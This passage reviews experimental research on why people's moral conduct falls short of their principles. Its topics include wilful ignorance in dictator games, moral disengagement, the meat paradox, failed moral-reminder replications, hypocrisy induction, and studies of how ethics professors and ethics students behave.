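Ruth could keep her conscience quiet by never looking up the legal minimum wage. Economists study this kind of behaviour, called strategic or wilful ignorance, with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. It is a dictator game with only two options:

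| Option | Dictator receives | Receiver gets, version 1 | Receiver gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In version 1, a dictator who chooses option B over option A gives up $1 so that the receiver gains $4. When dictators knew they were playing version 1, 74 per cent chose B. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44 per cent did not click, and that 86 per cent of these chose A. Among the dictators in this second group who were playing version 1, 37 per cent chose B, compared with 74 per cent of those who knew from the start.

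Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who act fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and Weiss proposed a kinder reading: some people may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help someone. But Spiekermann also argues that people ought to find out a morally important fact when doing so is easy and might lead them to act better. The role-reversal test supports him, since few receivers would accept losing $4 because the dictator preferred not to click a button.

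Later researchers asked whether the result came from the button. Clicking takes effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission more mildly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the receiver's payoffs. Dictators had to open one folder, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78 per cent to 22 per cent. These percentages fit groups of nine, with seven fair choices in one and two in the other, and the reported probability of 0.028 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, so this small experiment is not conclusive by itself.

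*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) provides much stronger evidence of the same pattern, from four studies with 4,626 people. Between 62 and 72 per cent of dictators avoided learning the consequences of their choice. In the three studies that made the comparison, about a third of dictators took the selfish option when they knew the consequences, compared with 53 to 59 per cent when they could remain ignorant.

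In a new condition, the dictator's payoff went to a third person, so neither option benefited the dictator. Dictators in this condition had no selfishness to excuse, yet between 41 and 55 per cent still avoided the information. In the first study, avoidance fell from 67 to 54 per cent, so concern for one's image could explain at most 13 of the 67 points, or 19 per cent of the avoidance. In the other studies the maximum was 24, 22 and 34 per cent. An older method, which counts all avoidance beyond the rate of openly selfish choices as excuse-making, would have put the figure at just over half.

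The rest of the avoidance has more ordinary causes. When Exley and Kessler removed any conflict between the two players' payoffs, avoidance in the condition without personal gain fell by 7 to 12 percentage points, which suggests that some people dislike choosing between others or dislike bad news. When people first had to decide whether to reveal the information and could not skip past it, avoidance among those with their own money at stake fell from 47 to 25 per cent. Laziness, inattention and confusion probably explain much of the avoidance that had looked calculated. But people were not indifferent to the payoffs, since 98 per cent chose the option that was better for both players when there was one and they were given the information.

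*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 56 effects from games of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. The researchers also found evidence that some people wanted an excuse that would protect their self-image. In an experiment by Lind and colleagues (2019), ignorance almost vanished when another person could impose the information anyway, with 94 per cent of dictators choosing to find out for themselves.

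Strategic ignorance has the best replication record of any mechanism in this part of the literature, but only as a description of what people do. Many people don't ask a question even when asking is easy, and other people are worse off as a result. Only in a minority of cases do they avoid asking to protect their consciences. Ruth may have avoided looking up the minimum wage because she suspects the answer, or it may never have occurred to her to look.

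### Redescribing the act

People who already know the facts can still describe what they did in a way that eases their conscience. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, called this moral disengagement. In his account, people ordinarily keep to their standards because they expect to feel guilty if they don't, but they can avoid the guilt by redescribing what they do. They may give the act a worthy purpose or a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They may shift responsibility to a boss or spread it across a group. They may play down the harm, blame the victim, or think of the victim as less than human. Ruth could call the $10 "helping him out", point out that the family next door pays $8, or tell herself that he should have asked for more.

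In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson had students punish groups of people for poor decisions by giving them electric shocks at one of ten levels. No one actually received a shock. Some students heard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, others heard the group called animalistic and rotten, and others heard no description. Some believed they alone determined the shock, while others thought it would be an average of several people's choices. Students gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility. The insulting description had a bigger effect than shared responsibility, and students who heard it punished the group more than twice as severely as those who heard the flattering one.

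The experiment shows that a redescription can loosen people's restraint, but somebody else supplied it, so the result doesn't show that people invent such descriptions for themselves when they need an excuse. The students may also have taken the assistant's insult as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. No registered multi-laboratory replication appears to exist, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

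In an experiment by the economist James Konow (2000), as Spiekermann describes it, participants worked in pairs, and each person folded ten letters and stuffed them into envelopes. Konow then credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid participant, acting as dictator, divided the pair's total. An equal split looked fair because both had done the same work, but dictators could also tell themselves that each person should get back the money they had contributed to the total. On average, dictators kept 59 per cent.

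Konow then surprised the dictators with a second task, which was to divide money between two strangers who had the same credits as the first pair. Their own earnings did not depend on this division, but they still gave more to the better-credited stranger. Konow set aside dictators whose choices did not fit his theory, such as those who had kept less than half, and 39 per cent of the rest showed this bias. People who divided money between strangers without first dividing money between themselves and someone else split it equally.

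A dictator who was only greedy would have no reason to favour a stranger, so some of the dictators seem to have come to believe in the rule that had paid them. Spiekermann mentions one other possibility, that dictators identified with the stranger who resembled them, and he doesn't think anyone can fully rule it out.

Bicchieri and Chavez (2013) also found convenient beliefs about fairness in a different game. A proposer suggested how to split $10, and a receiver could accept the offer or reject it, in which case both got nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 and offer $2, or toss a coin to choose between the two. Most proposers and receivers agreed that $5 each was fair and $8 to $2 was not. They disagreed about the coin toss, which on average favours the proposer. Eighty-one per cent of proposers called it fair, but only 51 per cent of receivers did. Proposers also guessed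 that 76 per cent of receivers would find it fair, while receivers guessed 46 per cent.

People can also excuse their conduct by imagining things that never happened. In *Moral inconsistency*, Effron and Helgason (2023) list imagination, along with motivation and repetition, among the reasons people judge the same conduct differently on different occasions. Ruth could imagine that if she paid her cleaner $15 an hour, she could afford only half the hours, and conclude that paying $10 does the cleaner a favour. Such an excuse is hard to refute because nobody can check what would have happened.

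### The meat paradox

Many people say it is wrong to make animals suffer and would be distressed to see a calf slaughtered, but still eat veal. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. It is a useful test case because eating meat is common, legal and repeated several times a week. A person can also ease the conflict by changing one factual belief, about how much the animal can think and feel.

Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or nuts to eat, supposedly for a different study, and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt they owed moral concern to fewer animals, and gave a cow lower moral status, than those who had eaten nuts.

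Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this up in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). Participants first rated 32 animals on how willing they would be to eat them and on mental capacities such as feeling pain and fear. Animals that people were more willing to eat got lower mental ratings, with a correlation of about −0.4. The correlation proves little about motives, because people may prefer to eat animals that they already think have limited mental capacities.

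The other two studies are more informative. In one, participants thought of a cow and a sheep, one of which would go on living in a field while the other went to slaughter, and they attributed less of a mind to the one bound for slaughter. In the other, participants wrote about how farmers and slaughterhouses produce meat and learned that they would soon taste either meat or fruit. Those who expected meat then lowered their ratings of the animal's mind, while those who expected fruit did not.

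After writing about slaughter and then sitting down to eat, people changed their view of the animal in the direction that made it easier to eat, and only when the meal included meat. Lewis's account of fragmented beliefs can't easily explain this. The task put the principle and the practice side by side, and his account predicts that people would then correct one of their beliefs in whichever direction the evidence pointed.

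In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that people generally treat intelligence as an important reason for moral concern. They then told participants how intelligent certain animals were. The information affected the moral standing participants gave to tapirs and to an invented animal, but not to pigs, which many participants ate.

The different experiments suggest the same motive, but most are modest in size and come from a small group of researchers. Bastian's studies were also done before preregistration became common in psychology. Moral licensing seemed just as well supported at a similar stage, so these effects may well prove smaller. The pattern across the animals that people eat is the least surprising finding and the most likely to hold up. The claim that expecting to eat meat changes how people see an animal's mind needs more testing.

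The meat paradox also shows a limit of the role-reversal test. If cows barely suffered, that would be a relevant difference between cows and dogs, and a meat-eater who sincerely believes they barely suffer could accept the same reasoning from anyone. The test can expose a distinction that someone would drop if she were on the receiving end, but not a convenient factual mistake, because she would still believe it when she imagined the roles reversed.

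### Reminding people of the principle

If people act badly because the relevant principle has not come to mind, a reminder should help. The most famous experiment on this used the Ten Commandments as the reminder. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008) believed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, so thinking about morality should reduce cheating. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories and describe the original design in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*.

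In the original experiment, 229 participants first wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then had a few minutes to work on 20 grids of numbers, looking in each for two numbers that added to exactly 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would get $10 for each grid they had solved. Half the participants tore out the page with the grids and reported only their score, so they could cheat. The other half handed in their work.

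Participants who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids after listing books and 2.77 after listing commandments, an effect size (d) of 0.48. Those who could not cheat solved about three whichever list they made. It seemed that only the people who had listed books cheated.

Verschuere's team worked out their plan with the original researchers and preregistered it. Altogether 5,786 students took part, and the main analysis used the 4,674 from the 19 laboratories that met all the conditions or had permission to depart from them. The table compares the average differences in the number of grids that participants reported:

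| Comparison | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Commandments minus books, among people able to cheat | −1.45 | +0.11 |
| Able to cheat minus unable to cheat, after books | +1.16 | +0.15 |
| Able to cheat minus unable to cheat, after commandments | −0.35 | +0.24 |
| Commandments minus books, among people unable to cheat | +0.05 | +0.01 |

The reminder did not reduce cheating. People who had listed the commandments reported slightly more solved grids (d = −0.04, interval −0.12 to 0.04). Seven of the 19 laboratories found a difference in the original direction, but none of those differences was reliable. The results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and the effect did not depend on how religious the participants were.

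The students who had listed books hardly cheated (second row of the table), so a reminder had almost no cheating to reduce. The failed replication is therefore strong evidence against the claim that listing the Ten Commandments stops cheating in this task, but weaker evidence against the idea that a moral reminder can help where many people are cheating.

The original study may also have overstated how much people cheated. Verschuere and colleagues learned that the 2008 team had used participants' own reports when they could cheat, but had counted only the correct solutions on their pages when they could not. A participant who wrongly believed she had solved a grid would therefore look like a cheat only if she was in a group that could cheat. The replication used participants' own reports in both cases. The original's scoring method would explain part of the 1.16, but none of the difference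 between the commandments and the books, because both of those groups reported their own scores.

Medical Xpress (2018) reports two explanations that the replication team considered for the different result. The replication tested people in smaller groups, and students had perhaps become more aware of research on dishonesty. Neither explanation makes the claim useful in practice, because every session still had at least 50 people to keep answers anonymous, and a reminder that works only on people who have never heard of such research would be of little use.

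A well-known 2012 paper on moral reminders, by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

Batson's mirror, which made coin tosses come out fair in a small experiment, may have worked differently from a list of commandments. A mirror makes people look at themselves as they act, while someone listing commandments has no particular reason to connect them with grids of numbers. People can be reminded of a principle without connecting it to the situation in front of them. Only about half of the Geneva pupils linked each news item with the right it was meant to illustrate.

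### Confronting people with their own lapses

Hypocrisy induction is a procedure that aims to make people consider a principle and their own conduct together. A participant first speaks in public for a standard she already accepts, then recalls times she failed to meet it. Because she has just recommended the standard to others, she can't easily disown it, so it is easier for her to change her conduct.

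In the best-known experiment, Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1994) worked with 72 sexually active students, all of whom learned about condoms and AIDS. Some recorded a speech recommending condoms, supposedly for use in high schools, and some listed times when they had not used one. A group of 18 did both, and three other groups of 18 did one or neither. All of them could then spend some of the money they had earned on condoms:

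| What participants did | Bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Recorded a speech and recalled lapses | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Recalled lapses only | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Received information only | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Recorded a speech only | 6 of 18 (33%) |

Preaching alone had no effect, which fits the idea that people can praise a standard without applying it to themselves. The group that both preached and recalled their lapses clearly did better than the group that only received information. However, its advantage over the group that only recalled their lapses was a difference of six people, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance on a two-sided exact test. The method's most distinctive claim, that people need both steps, is therefore its least certain.

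An earlier experiment, by Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992), used the same method on 80 women leaving a university swimming pool during a water shortage. Women who signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers and answered questions about their own wasteful habits showered for about three and a half minutes. Women who did neither showered for about five minutes, and those who did only one were in between. An observer timed the showers without the women's knowledge, so they could not have been trying to impress her.

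Later researchers have used the procedure to promote recycling, road safety and other causes. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo and colleagues, 2019) combined these experiments and found that, on average, the procedure changes both people's intentions and their behaviour. The evidence is better than that for the Ten Commandments effect or moral licensing, but publication bias may have inflated the average, and no one seems to have tested hypocrisy induction in a registered replication as large as the one by 25 laboratories. The effect most likely exists but is smaller than the jump from 44 to 83 per cent suggests.

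Moral pressure may also drive people back to ignorance. Vu, who led the meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, suggests that strongly moral language threatens people's view of themselves and so encourages them not to find out. She recommends making the ethical option the default, or encouraging people to think well of a good deed, rather than making them feel guilty. Researchers have yet to test this systematically. It doesn't obviously conflict with hypocrisy induction, because participants in those experiments had to compare their principles with their conduct, while Ruth can avoid the comparison by putting down the newspaper.

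### Noticing inconsistency in others

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants reviewed judgments for consistency, and in both experiments they were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own.

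The second experiment tested three explanations. The first was that people defend their own judgments because they want them to be right. Psychologists often say that such motivated reasoning weakens when people have to account for their views, but varying whether participants were accountable to others had no effect. The second was that people make less effort with their own judgments. Participants did spend significantly more time on other people's, but this explained only a fraction of the difference. The third was that people fail to see the reasons behind other people's judgments, and so mistake a defensible pair of answers for a contradiction. If so, participants should have been less confident about other people's judgments, but the researchers found no support for this.

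The fact that accountability changed nothing in Luptakova's experiment is little evidence about whether self-interest was at work there, because accountability can also fail to reduce a bias that plainly comes from self-interest. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports studies of a bias in which people think better of a wrongdoer who benefits them. In the first study, 688 people learned that a "decider" had divided a penalty between them and another participant, and then rated the decider's character. Telling people about the bias beforehand removed it. In three further studies with 2,239 people, making them justify their ratings did not reduce it.

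Luptakova and colleagues found the same difference for judgments that had nothing to do with morality. A wish to feel virtuous can't explain that, although a wish to feel sensible might. Another possible explanation is that people see only the two answers someone else gives but remember the thinking behind their own, and each of their own answers may still seem reasonable when recalled by itself. This would fit Lewis's idea of separate fragments. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, and the researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

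LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) explains that they think the result is more a reason to ask other people to examine our moral views than a reason for each of us to be more self-critical. This suggestion doesn't depend on the mechanism behind the result.

Noticing a bias may not be enough to remove it. Cusimano and Lombrozo report in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* that people often know they are favouring a belief for moral reasons, and feel justified in holding it even when they think they lack evidence for it. If a neighbour pointed out the gap between Ruth's principle and the $10, she might already know about it.

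## Observation of ethics professors and of everyday behaviour

Ruth may never have compared her principle with what she pays her cleaner, but ethics professors make such comparisons for a living. They study and teach arguments about whether people may eat meat, or keep money that could save a stranger's life. If the gap between principle and practice came mainly from not thinking enough about principles, ethicists should show less of it than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust, of Stetson University, tested this by comparing ethicists with other professors.

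### What thinking about ethics might do

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, distinguish four simple views of what philosophical reflection does. On the "booster" view, it leads people to moral truths and so to better conduct. On the "epiphenomenalist" view, it changes neither their opinions nor their conduct. On the "rationalization" view, people act first and then adjust their opinions to fit, which may leave their conduct unchanged (the "inert" version) or make it worse by supplying excuses (the "toxic" version). On the "motivationally ineffectual discovery" view, people learn what is right but behave as before.

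These views predict different things about ethicists compared with other professors:

| View | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their opinions and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Better | Closer |
| Epiphenomenalist | The same | The same |
| Inert rationalization | The same | Closer |
| Toxic rationalization | Worse | Closer |
| Ineffectual discovery | The same | Perhaps looser |

The predictions hold only if ethicists think more than other professors about moral questions in their own lives and the groups are otherwise alike. Neither assumption is certain. A philosopher who studies whether moral truths exist may never apply her work to everyday choices such as what to eat, and people may go into ethics because they already worry about how they behave.

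### What 573 professors said and did

In February and March 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states, chosen because the researchers already had professors' voting records from there. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents first rated actions from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good) and then reported their own conduct on eight issues. The online version had no back button, so nobody could soften a principle after admitting to breaking it. The study appeared in a journal as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). These were its main results:

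| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating the meat of mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Called giving 10% of one's income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Called regular voting good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
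| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Called not consistently answering student emails bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Replies to three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Called not being a registered organ donor bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |

The voting figures cover everyone who received the questionnaire, whether or not they answered it.

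The groups differed most in their opinions about meat, but the differences in whether they had eaten it the evening before were not statistically significant. Ethicists reported fewer meat meals per week than professors outside philosophy (4.1 against 5.3), but Schwitzgebel and Rust trusted the question about the last evening meal more, because a weekly average is easier to distort. Among people who said they ate meat once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the evening before, though the figure should have been at most 14 per cent, or one evening in seven.

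Strict vegetarianism is an exception in the ethicists' favour. Twenty-seven per cent of them said they never ate the meat of mammals, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 13 per cent of other professors. These claims seem largely honest, since only two of the 110 people who made them had eaten meat the previous evening.

The result on evening meals is also weaker evidence against ethicists than it looks. Among professors outside philosophy, 23 per cent of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it the evening before, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. Of the ethicists, 60 per cent called eating meat bad, so if their opinions had affected their meals to the same degree, about 34 per cent of them would have eaten meat (60 per cent × 23 per cent, plus 40 per cent × 51 per cent). The actual figure was 37 per cent. The survey was too small to distinguish this from 34 per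 cent, or from the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who had eaten meat. The ethicists' stricter opinions may therefore have affected their meals as much as other professors' opinions did, or not at all.

A gap does appear among individuals. Of the ethicists who called regularly eating meat bad, 27 per cent had eaten it the evening before. This group made up about one in six of all the ethicists. Some of them may eat meat only occasionally, and a person can think something somewhat bad without thinking it forbidden.

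Ethicists set the highest standard for charitable giving but did not give the most. Only 9 per cent said that the typical professor had no need to donate, compared with about a quarter of each other group, and those who named a percentage averaged 5.9, against 4.8 in the other groups. But ethicists who gave to charity gave about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. Respondents' views of how much a professor should give also correlated less strongly with their own giving among ethicists (0.33) than among other philosophers (0.46) or other professors (0.62).

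As their one direct measure of generosity, the researchers promised half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the questionnaire. Fifty-nine per cent of ethicists replied whether or not they were promised a donation. Only the other philosophers, who reported giving the least, replied noticeably more often when a charity would benefit (67 per cent against 59). That difference is barely significant on a one-sided test, and ignoring a questionnaire is a poor sign of how someone treats the needy.

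Voting gives the best support for inert rationalization. All three groups voted about equally often, but the more highly ethicists thought of voting, the more often they voted (a correlation of 0.36). The correlation was only 0.14 among other philosophers and 0.01 among other professors. If strong opinions had led some ethicists to vote more and weak ones had led others to vote less, ethicists' voting rates should have varied more than the other groups' rates, but they varied by the same amount. The simplest reading is that ethicists vote as often as they would have anyway and form an opinion of voting to match.

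### Claimed and measured replies to students

Professors' claims about their email were the least reliable. Over almost a year, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent each professor up to three messages that appeared to come from students, asking about things like office hours or a future class. In the questionnaire, 84 per cent of respondents claimed to answer at least 95 per cent of student emails, and about half claimed to answer all of them.

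The researchers then looked at 122 people who had claimed a perfect record, had received all three messages and whose email addresses certainly worked. Only 31 per cent had replied to all three, while 39 per cent had replied to two, 25 per cent to one and 4 per cent to none. Someone who answers 95 per cent of messages would answer all three about 86 per cent of the time. Across all respondents, the correlation between claimed and measured reply rates was only 0.14. Professors who called it bad not to answer students replied to 63 per cent of the messages, and those who didn't replied to 61 per cent.

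Some professors explained afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew, and nobody could have recognised the invented names. This may account for part of the difference, but they might also have drawn the distinction only after learning the result. They would be unlikely to accept it if they were students who needed an answer.

The three groups exaggerated about equally. Among philosophers who did not belong to the American Philosophical Association, 44 per cent of ethicists and 39 per cent of the others said they did. The researchers also counted suspicious answers, such as saying that one phones one's mother every week but last called her a month ago. Philosophers with at least two suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys slightly more strongly than the rest did. Any single suspicious answer may still be honest, because an unusual week can produce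 one.

Averaged over all the issues, the correlation between opinion and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and these differences were not reliable. A correlation does not measure the size of the gap between principle and practice. If everyone gave exactly half of what they thought they should, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone fell short. On organ donation and charity, ethicists held stricter opinions than professors outside philosophy but behaved about the same, so they fell further short of their own standards.

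### Library books, slammed doors and seventeen measures

Schwitzgebel, Rust and their colleagues also recorded how professors behaved when they had no reason to think anyone was studying them. At philosophy conferences they counted how often people talked during a lecture, let the door slam or left their cups behind, and checked who had paid the registration fee. They also found that 8.5 per cent of the ethics books off the shelf in libraries were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. Library records don't show who had kept the books, so this is weak evidence about professors.

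Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures of this kind, including those from the questionnaire. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. In an enlarged set of more than 3,000 test emails, ethicists replied to 62 per cent, other philosophers to 59 per cent and other professors to 58 per cent. These differences were also within the range of chance.

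This is good evidence that ethicists behave much like their colleagues in these respects. The researchers had to choose behaviour they could count, though, and they point out that they haven't examined whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology. Some of the norms are also debatable, since a philosopher may reasonably see no duty to join a professional society.

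### German-speaking and Chinese professors

In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a preregistered replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. As in the United States, ethicists reported behaving no better than other professors on nearly all the issues. On some issues, ethicists and other philosophers held more lenient opinions than professors in other fields, whereas the American ethicists had tended to be stricter where the groups differed.

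Vegetarianism was the main exception. The German-speaking ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly than the comparison groups and also reported eating less of it. Thirty per cent of them reported a strictly vegetarian diet, close to the 27 per cent in the American survey. The two countries' samples differed more from each other than the groups within them did, so where and when professors live seems to affect their diet more than whether they teach ethics.

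FORRT's *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, an online atlas entry, records the German replication as "mixed". That description fits the results on ethicists' opinions better than those on their conduct. Except on eating meat, the replication largely reproduced the earlier finding that ethicists behave no better.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, gave the questionnaire to professors in mainland China and added three issues drawn from Confucian virtues, such as keeping appointments. Ethicists again reported much the same conduct as others on most issues, but 76 per cent paid dues to an academic society, compared with 43 and 44 per cent in the other groups. They also ate fewer meals containing meat than professors outside philosophy (5.2 a week against 6.6). Only one of the 151 ethicists rated eating meat as bad, so a belief that it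 is wrong can't explain why they ate less of it. This is a reason for caution in interpreting the German result too.

The Chinese evidence is the weakest of the three. Only 8 per cent of the professors replied, ethicists replied about three times as often as the others, and some results changed when Hou and colleagues used the universities' classification of ethicists instead of the professors' own. Neither replication included direct observation, and the American email results show that professors' accounts of their own behaviour can be far from the record.

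The Chinese respondents were optimistic that philosophical reflection improves moral behaviour, giving an average answer of 7.4 on a nine-point scale.

### A class on the ethics of meat

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to become ethics professors, but they can randomly assign students to different lessons. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion sections covered the ethics of eating meat. Students read a short article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an optional video of factory farms. The other sections did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

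Two of the three researchers, Singer and Bradford Cokelet, expected students to buy less meat. Singer's book *Animal Liberation* has persuaded many readers to give it up. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because ethicists' opinions had seemed to make so little difference to what they ate themselves.

Singer and Cokelet correctly predicted that discussing the ethics of eating meat in class would reduce students' meat purchases. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, both among students assigned to discuss meat and among those assigned to discuss charity. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed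 meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

If the class changed the minds of only 14 per cent of students, and only they changed their diet, each would have had to give up nearly all meat on campus to produce a fall of seven points. More probably, some students who already disapproved of factory farming began to act on that view, or some who still approved cut back a little. The calculation is rough because the receipts and the questionnaire covered different sets of students, but it suggests that the class may have narrowed the gap for some students as well as changing others' principles.

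The receipts are an unusually good measure because students were buying their own lunches and the researchers obtained the records only afterwards, so no one was choosing food to please the researchers. Obtaining the records afterwards also meant that they could not preregister their analysis of the receipts. They had planned to measure food choices with $10 vouchers, but few students used them, and the researchers found no effect in the voucher data.

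Assignment to the sections was only partly random. In the spring the researchers filled paired sections gradually, so that students did not know which they were joining, but they could not repeat this in the autumn. Teaching assistants chose their own topics, and vegetarians led every section on meat. Those lessons therefore combined an argument with the example of a likeable person who lives by it, and the study can't separate their effects.

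Two news items describe how long the effect lasted. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, an early report from 2019, quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that meat purchases recovered in the two months they monitored. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* describes effects lasting weeks. Both periods are short compared with the twenty years that may have passed since a professor first read Singer.

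In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) gave 730 students the Rachels article and the discussion, and showed half of them a video as well. According to Faunalytics' piece of the same title, students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plants and then bought less meat. The video made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on shocking pictures. Because every student had the reading and the discussion, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes during the term caused the drop. This is less of a worry because the charity group's purchases didn't change in the first study. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020) in which students bought less meat after studying the ethics of eating it.

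### Why a lifetime of ethics might change so little

In a blog post, *the moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), Schwitzgebel imagines an ethicist who reads Singer, the objections and the replies, and concludes that eating factory-farmed mammals is wrong. She teaches the argument to her students and perhaps writes about it, but does not change what she eats. She admits that she is doing wrong rather than talking herself into an excuse.

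If people reasoned mostly to justify what they already do, few ethicists would eat meat while condemning it, because their training would help them find arguments for eating it. People who expect to eat meat do attribute less mental capacity to animals, and the voting results also fit this explanation. The ethicists' opinions on meat and charity do not, because they endorsed principles that made their own conduct look worse. A better test would question the same people repeatedly as their habits change. If reasoning mostly serves to justify behaviour, a student who moves in with meat-eaters should first eat more meat and later come to see it as more acceptable.

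Reasoning could also improve behaviour as much as it worsens it. One ethicist might be persuaded to give more to charity while another finds a clever reason to give nothing. The average would not change, but ethicists would differ from one another more than other professors do. Schwitzgebel and Rust found the same spread in all three groups, so ethicists don't seem to divide into the unusually good and the unusually bad. The effects could still cancel within one person, who gives more because of one argument and skips a vote because of another. To detect that, researchers could randomly give some people a strong argument for a demanding principle and others a plausible excuse, and measure what both groups do.

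Schwitzgebel later proposed a third explanation, aiming for moral mediocrity. He thinks most people want to be about as good as their peers, "not especially better, not especially worse", as Hou and colleagues put it. An argument may then convince an ethicist that she ought to give away a tenth of her income without leading her to do so, because she bases her giving on what people like her give. Ruth might likewise accept that $10 is too little but feel no need to pay more while the family next door pays $8, even if she has no good deed to her credit and doesn't describe the wage to herself in a favourable way.

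The moral mediocrity explanation fits the finding that ethicists hold stricter opinions but behave much like other people. It can also account for the Riverside students' behaviour. They spent 50 minutes discussing with classmates whether to eat meat, in a session led by a vegetarian, and may have come away thinking that people like them were cutting down. But the explanation can fit almost any result if researchers decide afterwards who someone's peers are. For example, they could say that an ethicist who eats no meat is copying the vegetarians in her department, or that one who eats meat is copying her neighbours.

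An experiment with four groups could separate the influence of arguments from that of peers. Some students would read Rachels' argument, some would read accurate figures showing that many students on campus are eating less meat, some would read both, and some neither. If people aim to be mediocre, the figures should change what they buy, while the argument alone should mainly change what they say. If the argument alone lowers meat purchases, without a vegetarian teacher or a class discussion, the mediocrity explanation is at best incomplete.

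Comparing ethicists with other professors may be misleading. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that ethicists might lack some ordinary moral feelings and reason their way up to the average, and that they might also reflect on their own lives no more than chemists do. Hou and colleagues make the second objection more forcefully, arguing that these studies test the effect of being an ethicist, not of reflection. Researchers could help settle the matter by following people from before graduate school into their careers and by asking professors how often they think about the morality of what they do.

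### Five signals a day

Schwitzgebel and Rust chose the issues they asked about. In *Morality in Everyday Life* (*Science*, 2014), Wilhelm Hofmann, Daniel Wisneski, Mark Brandt and Linda Skitka let participants decide what counted as a moral matter. The researchers signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done something moral or immoral, been the target of such an act, seen one or heard about one.

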